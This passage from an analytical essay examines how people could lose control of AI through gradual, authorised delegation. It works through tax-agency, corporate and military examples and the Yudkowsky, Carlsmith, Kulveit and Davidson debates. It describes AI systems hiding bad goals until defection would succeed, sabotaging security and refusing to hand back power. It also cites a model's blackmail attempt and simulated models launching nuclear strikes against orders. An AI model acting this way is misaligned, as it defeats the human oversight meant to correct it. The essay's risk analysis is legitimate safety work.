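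Central banks are a useful check on the recovery test. The Bank of England sets interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government chooses, and Parliament could end the arrangement with an ordinary law. The European Central Bank's independence rests on treaties that every member state would have to agree to change, so taking its power back would be extremely difficult. Some critics call this undemocratic, but few would say Europe has lost control of its money. The treaties set the bank's main aim, governments choose its leaders, and the public can see whether prices are stable.

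A patient who accepts every recommendation her doctor makes gives the doctor almost all the real authority. She remains in control if she knows what she wants from the treatment, would notice if it failed, and could go to someone else. If she falls into a coma, she loses control, however good her care is. Chin and colleagues point out that a comatose person does not automatically suffer harm. Loss of control and harm are therefore separate questions, which Apollo's scale combines.

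The hardest case is a population that is content to leave power with its AI systems. Suppose people could take that power back without much difficulty, but for generations they choose not to. If they know roughly how else they might live and would notice if things got worse, they are still in control and have decided to leave things alone. If AI systems have shaped their wishes, or nobody can describe an alternative any more, their power to intervene means much less. In both situations, an observer would see only that nobody intervenes.

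### Delegation and abdication

Political scientists have faced this problem in studying the US Congress, which hands much of its power to committees, the president and government agencies. *The Logic of Delegation* (Kiewiet and McCubbins, 1991) argued that the result depends on how well Congress delegates, not how much. The conventional view had been that such delegation always ends in abdication, usually by degrees. A legislature abdicates when it gives up its say in policy, but one that delegates well still gets the policies it wants.

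McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* gives three conditions that must all hold for a principal to end up with choices it would not have made: the agent can act without prior consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check on it. The tax agency met the first condition when it let the system decide routine cases alone, and its checks have since weakened. Nobody at the agency knows what the system would do if it stood to gain by disobeying, so nobody there can tell whether its interests conflict with the agency's. Without a conflict, the agency would probably be satisfied with the results, but it would still have lost the means to correct them if they got worse.

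McCubbins also explained why a principal that rarely intervenes may still be in control. Agencies know that Congress can cut their budgets or overturn their decisions, so they take its wishes into account beforehand. Legislators also do not need to master the technical details. They can inspect agencies themselves, which McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called police-patrol oversight, or wait for affected groups to complain, which they called fire-alarm oversight. US law supports fire-alarm oversight by requiring agencies to announce planned rules, invite comments and justify their decisions with evidence. Critics such as Louis Fisher have doubted that Congress does enough oversight, because the benefits go to everyone and no single member has much reason to provide it. McCubbins replied that members gain credit with voters when they deal with complaints.

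Fire alarms, or complaints from the people affected, would protect people from some failures of authorised delegation to AI. Taxpayers who receive an excessive bill will appeal, and officers at the tax agency still hear appeals. But nobody appeals against a bill that is too low, and a slow change that affected everyone equally might give no group a particular reason to complain. Alarms also depend on people who can recognise a bad decision. If taxpayers leave both their returns and their appeals to AI systems, the agency will receive only the complaints that those systems file.

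### A working definition

People have lost control of AI systems when they can neither steer nor stop what the systems do. They can steer if a change in their wishes would reliably change the outcome, provided that they understand the main alternatives and did not simply absorb their wishes from the AI systems. They can stop the systems if they could take back the function they delegated in time to matter and without consequences they could not bear. A claim that control has been lost has to specify which people have lost it and over which function.

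This definition does not mention disobedience or approval. Approval affects who is responsible for a transfer of power and whether it was lawful, but a person who signs away control has still lost it. Authorised delegation therefore counts as loss of control if it leads to the state described, though most delegation does not. In its sixth year, the tax agency has a bad arrangement, but the country could still end it without serious harm, so it has not lost control of taxation. The country would have lost control if nobody outside the system could tell a fair audit from an unfair one and the state could not collect enough revenue to function without the system.

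Some cases are still hard to classify. An AI system might faithfully carry out people's wishes even though nobody could stop or remove it. People could then direct it only for as long as it continued to cooperate. Under the definition, they would not have lost control, but many would feel that they had. In the reverse case, people could shut all the systems down but would understand too little to direct them, so they could only accept whatever the systems did or do without them.

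The condition about wishes is also hard to apply. Parents, schools and newspapers all shape what people want, and there is no agreed point at which influence from an AI system would make a wish no longer a person's own. It is therefore unclear whether the contented population's wishes are still its own.

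## What happens to arguments about AI risk when there is no act of defection

People can lose control of AI systems that never disobey them, but the best-known arguments about AI catastrophe concern systems that do. Pessimists expect advanced AI systems to defect once they can win, and optimists expect people to prevent this or catch it early. Much of their disagreement is about how reassuring the good conduct of today's AI systems is. Authorised delegation is a problem for both arguments, because power can pass to AI systems that behave well throughout.

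### The pessimistic argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did much to popularise the argument that people will have only one real chance to get advanced AI right. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some day an AI system, alone or with others, will have a decisive defection opportunity, so it would succeed if it tried to take power.
2. Everything people know about the conduct of AI systems before then comes from situations in which defection would have failed.
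3. A system that intended to defect later would behave well in those situations, so good conduct there is weak evidence about what it will do when it can win.
4. If the system does defect at that point, people will be in no position to correct their mistake and try again.

Developers would therefore have to instil the right goals before they saw how a system behaves with a real chance of winning. Pessimists call this the "first critical try". A system could reach that point without escaping. If people authorised it to design new kinds of microorganism, for example, it might be able to do enormous harm without first breaking a rule.

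Bensinger and colleagues illustrated the third premise with a candidate for a powerful position. Giving the candidate power in a board game would not show an employer whether they would abuse real power. Even fairly unintelligent people can lie low and act nicely until they have a chance to seize power. A good theory of how training shapes later behaviour could in principle replace the missing observations, but its first real test would also come when a system was able to take over.

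These premises support the conclusion that good conduct is not enough to establish safety, but they do not show that AI systems will have bad goals. Bensinger and colleagues argue for that separately, reasoning that present methods train behaviour without reliably instilling goals, and they report that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Someone could accept all their claims about testing and still think disaster unlikely.

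The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, has developed a more cautious version. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith called the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". In a talk that September, Carlsmith used "dangerous input" for any situation in which an AI system has a non-trivial chance of disempowering humanity. Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on the dangerous ones too. A single success would not end the problem, because people will keep building new systems that face the same choice. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems improve. For instance, a system that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on most of the computers available for testing it.

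In an earlier essay, Carlsmith restated the "first critical try" as a prediction that humanity will enter a "global vulnerability condition", which resembles Apollo's state of vulnerability. People would then keep their power only because they had restricted what AI systems could do, or because systems with a real chance of taking power chose not to. This version does not depend on a single AI system that can defeat everyone, because several systems might do so together, or each might stop serving people for its own reasons.

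### The optimistic argument

The optimistic argument also has four premises:

1. People can test AI systems in far more situations than they could ever test a human being.
2. Systems with a disposition to defect will mostly reveal it early, when they are still clumsy and the damage is small.
3. Security measures, laws and other AI systems make defection unlikely to succeed, so a sensible system will not attempt it.
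4. When one generation of AI systems behaves well with more power, that is evidence that the next generation will too, and the trusted systems can help people check their successors.

Carlsmith's work contains some of the best support for these premises, though he is not simply an optimist. He is confident that his friend Bob would not shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, although Bob has never had the chance. People can sometimes predict how someone will act in a new situation from what they know of that person's character. Researchers could test an AI system in an enormous number of situations, changing one detail at a time and repeating the tests after every round of training, which no psychologist can do with a person. Carlsmith thinks that such work might soon justify as much trust in an AI system as people place in one another, though he would not want any human to have the option of taking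 over the world either.

Pessimists reply that a system with a chance to win is in a new kind of situation, but new situations do not always differ in ways that matter. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a discussion of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes the objection that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, pessimists must explain why having a chance to win would change a system's behaviour. Their explanation applies only to a system that is already waiting for that chance.

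Many people became more worried about AI when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved strangely. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, argued that if Sydney's behaviour was evidence of danger, the lack of similar behaviour in later assistants should count as evidence of safety.

The third premise, about deterrence, depends on what a system stands to gain. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. On a simple reading, she steals only if

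pG + (1 − p)F > S,

where p is her chance of success, G is the value to her of a successful theft after subtracting her distaste for the means, F is the value of a failed attempt, and S is the value of carrying on honestly. If G is 100, F is −100 and S is 20, she needs a better than 60% chance of success. Employers can therefore keep her honest without relying on her to be a saint. They can pay her well, which raises S, or install better locks, which lowers p.

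As p approaches 1, the fear of failure stops mattering. A system certain to win would defect whenever G was greater than S. Carlsmith thinks that much of the older literature on AI risk concentrated on this extreme case, and he doubts that the first superintelligent system, one vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task, would necessarily be in that position. Earlier AI systems would already have changed the world and might be guarding against it. But people who depend on those earlier systems for protection are vulnerable if the systems also defect.

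### What a clean record is worth

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system would defect if it could succeed, and suppose their tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests never detect such a system, a clean result leaves the chance at 20%. If they detect it half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 11%, and if they detect it nine times in ten, to about 2.4%.

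Pessimists and optimists can agree on this arithmetic but differ over the detection rate, which a later section on safety evidence discusses. Under authorised delegation, even a perfect detection rate would not reduce a large part of the risk.

### What delegation does to the pessimistic argument

In the tax agency story, the AI system behaves as well at the fourth step as it did at the first. It may be able to defect by then, but the transfer of power does not depend on its doing so. Its early conduct accurately predicts its later conduct, so pessimists cannot say that the officials were misled. The officials also had several chances to correct their mistakes, since each step was a separate decision.

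Without an act of defection, pessimists can no longer appeal to a single untested moment, on which much of their argument depended. They can still say that the outcome might be irreversible, but they need a different explanation of how people would reach it.

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) excludes voluntary transfers of power from "loss of control", so it uses the term more narrowly than the previous section does. Carlsmith accepted that a voluntary transfer could turn out badly. But he thought researchers had too often confused the problem of stopping AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure the results are good if AI systems hold power anyway. Separating the two makes technical work on the first more manageable, but even a complete solution to the first would do little to solve the second.

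An exchange at Carlsmith's September talk showed how hard it is to keep revolt and gradual disempowerment apart. He had told the audience that he meant a violent and recognisable revolt, not gradual disempowerment. He then compared AI systems with humans, who came to dominate chimpanzees although no individual human conquered them and humanity never coordinated to do it. Someone objected that humans had never risen up against chimpanzees in a single event. Carlsmith agreed and said that the analogy had many limitations. One limitation is that chimpanzees never authorised anything, but the comparison still shows that a species can lose most of its power without a decisive moment.

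Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries that superintelligent AI will confer enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not it gets out of control. He considers it a mistake to conclude that there is little to fear from AI because it is unlikely to revolt. People could make the same mistake about delegation, since its danger does not depend on a revolt either.

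Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, go further than most doubters by denying that even the most notorious incidents, such as an Anthropic model's attempt at blackmail and the breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, are evidence of rogue AI. In their view, a language model continues whatever story its context has started and cannot assess whether the plan makes sense. Their conclusion is debatable, because a system that carries out a harmful plan can do the same damage whether or not it has reflected on the plan. If they are right, pessimists would have less reason to expect a calculated betrayal, but the tax agency would have handed its audits to a system that could not question a foolish instruction.

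### What delegation does to the optimistic argument

Optimists cannot rely on AI systems' good conduct as a sign that authorised delegation is going well, because people would also see good conduct if it were going badly. If a clean record is equally likely in both cases, even a long one does not help anyone tell them apart. Ten faultless years at the tax agency would be strong evidence that the system was competent and some evidence that it was loyal, but they would not show whether the agency could still manage without it.

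The other premises have the same problem. Testing for defection and deterring it can't prevent a transfer of power in which no system defects. Other AI systems could guard the agency's system perfectly without slowing the transfer, because the agency approves every step.

Successful oversight may even speed up delegation. A director who has seen a system pass every test has good reason to give it more to do and check it less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The optimists' fourth premise, that each generation's record supports trust in the next, then describes how delegation proceeds. Carlsmith foresees a similar temptation even without competitive pressure. Once AI systems have a better idea than people do of what people would really want, it may seem natural to defer to them about more and more.

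For this reason, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes gradual disempowerment as a "Phase 2" problem. People reach the second phase only if they survive the first by solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. The two phases overlap somewhat, since people are already delegating to systems whose alignment nobody can guarantee. But the division correctly implies that success in the first phase would not remove the later risk.

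Oversight is still a good idea. A clean record on a good test lowers the chance of defection, and an agency that stopped testing its system would be in greater danger. But a lower chance of defection does not mean a lower chance of losing control by every route.

### The pessimists' reply: delegation creates the opportunity

Pessimists can answer that delegation only postpones the untested moment. An AI system with little power may have no chance of defecting successfully, but people can give it one by putting it in charge of enough. Carlsmith placed possible disasters on a spectrum, based on how much power the AI systems were given and how much they seized. At one end, a system escapes from a secure laboratory and takes over after starting with almost nothing. At the other, AI systems already run the companies, courts, governments and armed forces when they begin to defect, and people cannot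 stop them. A system that does most of a laboratory's security work can also sabotage its computer security more easily.

Bensinger and colleagues expect a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable before it acts, though a system could also become indispensable through honest work alone. They warn that shutting down advanced AI will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on it.

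An invented example shows how good oversight could increase the risk of defection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government's AI system would defect if it could succeed, and the government is cautious enough that the system has only a 5% chance of ever getting such an opportunity. The chance of a successful defection is then 1%. Thorough tests lower the chance that the system would defect to 2.4%, and the reassured government delegates so much that the chance of an opportunity rises to 60%. The chance of a successful defection is now about 1.4%. It has grown because the chance of an opportunity rose twelvefold, while the chance that the system would take it fell only about eightfold. If the chance of an opportunity had risen to only 30%, the overall risk would have fallen to about 0.7%. Whether oversight reduces the risk of defection therefore depends partly on how much more people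 delegate once they are reassured.

The reply also covers when the test would come. Carlsmith imagined a dictator who voluntarily hands control of the army to an AI general. The general has not defected by accepting control, but it would defect if it refused to return the army when the dictator asked. Under authorised delegation, the first serious attempt to take power back could therefore be the first critical try, and without that attempt nobody would find out how the system would have responded.

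The main weakness of the reply is that delegation may remove an AI system's reason to defect even as it provides the means. In the inequality above, suppose that G is 100, F is −100, and S, the value of honest work to the system, is 20 at first. The system would defect only if its chance of success were above 60%. If delegation gives it most of what it wants, S might rise to 80, and the required chance would rise to 90%. Delegation also raises p, so the outcome depends on whether p or the required chance rises faster. A system that received everything it wanted would never defect, but people would still have lost whatever the system had taken from them.

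### The optimists' reply: small steps give feedback

Optimists can answer that people know how to manage gradual change. Each step is small enough to study, and its mistakes are small enough to repair. If the tax agency's system decides routine cases badly, officers learn of it through appeals and can decide not to hand over the audit rules too. Gradual delegation therefore allows many tries, which weakens the pessimists' argument because it depended on there being only one.

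People also choose which powers to hand over and in what order. Carlsmith argues in another essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that an AI system has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. A government could limit those situations by withholding certain functions, such as command of the army, from the system.

The value of having many chances depends on whether people would notice a problem in time. Suppose the tax agency reviews its delegation once a year, and each review has a 10% chance of revealing a bad arrangement. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it within twenty years is 88%. But in the earlier example, withdrawal stopped being worthwhile during the sixth year. Only the first five reviews come soon enough, and the chance that at least one of them reveals the problem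 is 41%. If all five rely on the same audit rules and miss the same things, the chance could be as low as 10%.

An agency can improve these figures. It could vary its methods, bring in outside reviewers, or keep the small team of assessors that makes withdrawal easier. Gradual delegation therefore has an advantage over a sudden seizure of power, because it leaves time for these improvements, but only if people use that time. What the reviewers look for also matters, because a review that checks only for errors and broken rules will pass a harmful arrangement as well as a good one.

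### The replies in the three cases

The first section distinguished an obedient AI system, a system that would defect if it needed to, and a group of systems with no shared aim. The table applies the main claims to each.

| Claim | Obedient system | System that would defect if necessary | Many systems with no shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct now is weak evidence of good conduct later | False | True | True of the group, even if each member is reliable |
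| A decisive test lies ahead | Only for the institution | Yes, if people try to take power back | Only for the group at full scale |
| Catching and deterring defectors keeps people in control | False | True only while defection would fail | Not enough if no system defects |
| Small steps let people notice problems and stop | True if they look and can judge | True until defection would succeed | True if enough principals act together |

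The pessimists' reply that delegation may give the system an opportunity to defect fails if the system is obedient, because it will not take that opportunity. The optimists are right to trust such a system, and are wrong only if they infer that the people in charge are safe. Nobody has tested whether the officials could do the work themselves. If the whole country depends on the system, the first attempt to manage without it could be disastrous, even though there has been no betrayal.

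The optimists' reply is strongest here, because an obedient system will answer questions honestly and officials could order it to help train its own replacements. Some researchers expect more from corrigible AI, meaning systems that help people correct and redirect them. They hope such a system would work as an extension of its user, somewhat like an artificial leg, and so prevent gradual disempowerment altogether. It might well do so for a director who used it to understand the agency better, but a director who used it to avoid understanding the agency would still lose control, even though the system was obedient.

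If the system would defect when necessary, the pessimists' argument still mostly holds. Even withdrawing part of its authority might not reveal this, because the system could give up one function to keep the rest. The optimists are still right that people can safely stop delegating as long as defection would fail. At the agency's first step, the system only drafts decisions, and officials can remove it whatever its goals. But they have to stop before they know whether they need to, and the system's good record will be the main argument against stopping.

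Both arguments need changes when there are many systems that share no aim. Tests of single systems may not predict what the group will do, and nobody can test an entire automated economy in a laboratory, so something like a first critical try remains. But the absence of a hidden plan helps the optimists, because a group without one has no reason to behave well during small trials and badly later. If taxpayers' systems and the agency's system together start to erode tax revenue, the effect may show up in one region or industry first.

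Stopping the AI systems is harder in this case because the agency can switch off only its own, while taxpayers and banks control theirs. People could lose control of the tax system even if the AI systems deterred one another from seizing power and every taxpayer, bank and official kept full control of their own software.

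## Why people and institutions keep delegating

An official who understands all these dangers may still approve the next step, because refusing also has drawbacks. The tax agency would still have its backlog, and a company that refused might lose customers to one that agreed. As Kulveit and colleagues argued, each approval also makes institutions depend a little less on people.

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence that nobody designed, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that ruins its population will have little to tax. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit argued that institutions serve human interests mostly because they need people in these ways. If he is right, institutions will serve those interests less well when AI systems do the work better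 than people.

### The economy

In the economy, delegation starts when a firm replaces some of its staff with AI systems because the systems are cheaper or faster. Its competitors then do the same or lose business. Once a system has learned a job, the firm can run thousands of copies, whereas every new employee needs training. Firms adopt AI faster than regulators respond. When people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which makes the next replacement easier to justify.

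When AI replaces workers, wages make up a smaller share of income. Firms produce what sells, so people with less to spend have less influence over what is made. Workers also lose the power to refuse, such as an engineer's power to reject an unsafe bridge. Some influence may pass to AI before any jobs disappear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values even while people still do part of it.

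Earlier automation left most people much richer, which is an obvious reason for doubt. When machines took over weaving and ploughing, people moved to jobs that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues replied that people can do this only if such jobs exist, and that AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including whatever new work the economy creates. This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far, but if progress stalled, the older pattern might return.

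People may also go on preferring humans as nannies, priests or musicians. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60. AI then raises output to 1,000, and people earn 100 in jobs where customers insist on a human. Their income has risen by two thirds, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%. This would be relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence although they may be better off. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer get what they need. A lasting preference for human workers is a good defence against poverty, but it protects influence less well, because a strike by musicians would put little pressure on a government.

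In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson objected that people can have economic power without wages, because they own the capital and AI systems could invest it for them. If the systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among systems that developers can copy cheaply may push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Davidson accepted that wealth would be concentrated in few hands, but argued that this would not disempower everyone.

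Kulveit answered in a comment on Davidson's essay that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does today. One reply was that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit also doubted that ownership guarantees control, since British customs officers still collect duties in the name of a monarch who has hardly any say in how the government spends the money.

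Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, gave a different example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. But they did not become poor. Davidson is right that competition does not force anyone to give property to an AI system, because an owner can let a system make money without supervision and still own the proceeds.

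Competitive pressure to automate already exists. But workers still receive more than half of national income in most rich countries, so a collapse in their share is still a prediction.

### The state

Governments depend on wage earners who can withhold taxes, officials who can resign, and soldiers and police who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the administration and policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

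Oil-dependent states are the nearest existing comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have depended more on oil income than on their citizens' labour. The paper exaggerates in saying that most of these countries' citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their people but give them little say in government, so they are better evidence of lost influence than of lost income. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found oil. A country with strong institutions may therefore keep them after its government stops needing its citizens' work, though Norway still needs workers and officials.

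Voters would keep their legal rights, including the right to remove a government that neglected them. But courts, officials and police have to enforce those rights, and their work would be increasingly automated too. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become something like full-time activists. If their only income were a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, they could increase it only by persuading the government to pay their group more.

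Davidson accepted much of this argument for ordinary citizens, but he did not see how the leaders of governments and AI companies would also lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned. Kulveit replied that this depends on whom a government's systems serve. If they serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the systems produce. If they serve a president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to resist.

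Davidson asked why leaders would not foresee their loss of influence and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's account leaves these questions largely open. One possible answer is that formal aims are vague enough to allow many policies, but that shows only how leaders could lose influence, not that they would. The case that most citizens could lose power to a small elite is stronger than the case that the elite would then lose it to AI.

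### Culture

Ideas have always needed human minds to spread. A belief that led its followers to stop eating or raising children would tend to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI weakens this constraint, because AI systems can produce stories and news, keep people company, and pass ideas to one another. An idea could then spread even if it harmed the people who held it. Davidson, who rejected much of their paper, thought this was a great point.

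*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point for the whole process, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions. The evidence for this is mixed. The experiment on X described earlier found a lasting effect on political attitudes. But when researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election, the users' attitudes hardly changed. People already get much of their culture through algorithms, but the idea that culture will stop depending on people is still a forecast.

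Davidson expected people to keep control through what they choose to consume, because those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and others would copy the people who flourished. Kulveit thought this treated people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He pointed out that anonymous accounts on X, whose owners have almost no money, can influence some of the richest people in the world.

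Another commenter on Davidson's essay was more hopeful, noting that members of the French court read Voltaire, although he was hostile to them, because few writers were as witty. The commenter argued that AI would end this scarcity of good writing. Even if groups that favoured human interests paid for only 1% of all content, that might be enough to produce some that was as engaging as anything else, and readers could choose it. This works if readers can tell whose interests a text serves. Duvenaud expects people to notice some of AI systems' biases but still to consider the systems the most trustworthy source, much as people use Wikipedia on politically disputed subjects.

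### How losses in one domain weaken the others

Kulveit noticed that people answered a concern about one part of society by relying on another. When he described the loss of economic power, they expected the state to redistribute income. When he explained why states might care less about citizens, they relied on culture and democratic institutions, and when he raised culture, they returned to economic or political remedies. Kulveit thought each answer was reasonable on its own. But the economy, the state and culture would all need people less at the same time, so each might fail just when the others depended on it.

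Suppose that the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people's influence, and that any one of them is enough to protect it. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% if their failures are independent, and 20% if a shared cause makes them always fail together. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

The connections between domains could also work in people's favour. Davidson asked why domains that now serve people fairly well would not keep one another on course. Voters could, for example, tax AI companies and use the money to support independent journalism. A co-author of the paper replied that the worst danger was the cultural spread of the idea that it is good to hand AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could encourage such ideas, but doubted that people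 would end up powerless if no AI system sought power.

### The production web

Critch's "production web", the story from the first section about automated firms that trade mainly with one another, shows how competition could drive the economic part of this process. In the first version, companies buy software that recommends business decisions and soon let it manage their staff. Eventually, automated firms in construction, materials and utilities need no outside company, and one of them builds software that does engineering work and improves the management software.

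Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Customers get cheap goods and departing employees get generous retirement packages, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered. The boards no longer know whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. In another version, some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines do not.

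Critch argued that competition would push firms towards automation whichever of them went first. Critch compared this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Critch therefore wanted less competitive pressure, better ways for firms to cooperate, and AI systems that care about people's survival.

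The story does not fully explain why a company whose AI systems served its shareholders would harm them. An honest system could warn the board, but the board might have told it to consult people less often. Suppose the directors approve major deals once a week while a rival's system closes them within an hour. To keep up, the directors switch to monthly reviews, then yearly ones, and the system does as they ask. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but a company that did so alone would lose deals to faster rivals. A separate problem is that no board approves the resulting economy as a whole.

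This explains how directors could lose oversight, but not why people would run out of food. Shareholders who still received profits could buy food, and governments could protect farmland. The story's ending also requires that firms that reinvest everything outgrow those that pay their owners, and that governments fail to intervene. Firms already copy one another's automation, but there is no self-sufficient network of the kind Critch described.

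### Whether aligned advisers would prevent it

Davidson was optimistic mainly because leaders with aligned AI would have truthful, superintelligent advisers. A handful of countries and companies lead in AI, so relatively few people would have to agree on a remedy. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Like the optimists in the previous section, Davidson expected gradual change to leave time for corrections, and he concluded that much of the work on gradual disempowerment could wait.

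One reply beneath the essay was that political leaders already appoint or listen to bad advisers. Another was that leaders might take a good warning seriously and carry on anyway. Someone could knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for an AI system taking over afterwards. If enough people took such deals, others would have to compete with them in the short term or lose everything before any AI system took over. Even leaders who wanted to stop might disagree about how to share the gains from stopping.

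Kulveit questioned where the advisers would come from. A powerful system would probably be the product of a large company or a government, rather than a faithful personal representative that someone runs at home. By the time it was built, weaker AI systems would already have changed what that institution wanted.

Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and developers stop offering AI that is truthful about subjects that make them look bad. The companies come to believe their products are honest, so even their own staff lack reliable AI advice. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because customers need truthful answers wherever they can check them, and honesty there might carry over to other subjects. He guessed that all humans being disempowered despite solved alignment was about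 ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a misalignment catastrophe.

The two sides partly mean different things by alignment. Davidson thought the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depended on misalignment or left power with a few people. Kulveit agreed if "aligned" means that a system pursues what humanity as a whole would want, but disagreed if it means roughly that the system does what its developer wants and approves, which is close to the narrow sense. Even using the narrow sense, Davidson was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

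### Military delegation

Armed forces face harsher competition, because a state that falls behind may lose a war. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argued that commanders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. Failing to adopt them may even seem irresponsible. As operations become faster and more complex, people can no longer supervise them usefully, which creates a reason to automate the supervision as well.

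Defence contractors have already built software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and several have formed partnerships with AI companies. The US Department of Defense has a strategy for linking its forces through shared data, in which AI helps commanders interpret information and decide faster. The strategy also covers the communications used to command nuclear forces. These developments do not mean that AI has replaced commanders. In 2025 the US government's auditors were still recommending that the department find a way to measure the programme's progress.

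Fear of a rival can lead both sides to automate, as an invented example shows. Two states each decide whether to automate control of their missile forces or keep people in charge. If both keep people in charge, each values the result at 3. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both automate, each gets 1, because neither has an advantage and accidental war is more likely. Each state does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

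In the same example, each state is always better off if its rival keeps people in charge. Fujimoto and Benz suggested on similar grounds that the best arms control might involve each country insisting that its adversary keep humans in control of its forces. They reasoned that AI systems without compassion might be more dangerous than an enemy's officers. They also feared that if an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack, its owners might be unable to explain the failure convincingly or promise that it would not happen again.

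Fujimoto and Benz cited the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose warning system reported in September 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov distrusted the report and declared it a false alarm instead of following procedure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Americans were safer because a Soviet officer was willing to disobey, and an obedient machine in his place might have passed the warning on. One incident doesn't show that people are generally more cautious than machines, and a frightened officer could make a false alarm worse.

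Experiments with language models give some reason for concern. Fujimoto and Benz described simulations in which five models acted as national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, and most made some violent or nuclear choices, though rarely. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders, which would be disobedience rather than a failure of delegation. The models in both studies are now old, and acting in a simulation is different from commanding real forces.

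Davidson's point about repeated dealings applies here, since few states have such weapons. Suppose the two states face the choice every year, and if either cheats, both automate for good. A state then does better by keeping the bargain if it values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. But the threat works only if each state can detect cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas software is easy to hide and change, and Fujimoto and Benz acknowledged that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify what a military AI system will do.

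A treaty could, like some existing legal rules, require an officer to approve every launch, but even honest compliance might not achieve much. If the system gives the officer 20 seconds to decide and no independent information, the officer's authority is mostly formal. Inspectors could check that the system requires approval far more easily than they could check that officers have enough time to think before giving it.

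## Many approved steps, no approved whole

Even an official with plenty of time to think usually approves only one step. At the tax agency, the director let the system decide routine cases, the board passed its audit rules and the minister agreed to a budget. Nobody asked them, or the voters, whether an AI should run most of the tax system. Economists and political theorists studied this gap between approving each step and approving the result long before anyone connected it with AI.

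### The tyranny of small decisions

In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn used an example from Ithaca, New York, where he taught. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the town's passenger trains ran in all weathers but were slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little and closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. The commuters had chosen how to travel one trip at a time, but the railway had to make a single decision about whether to keep the service.

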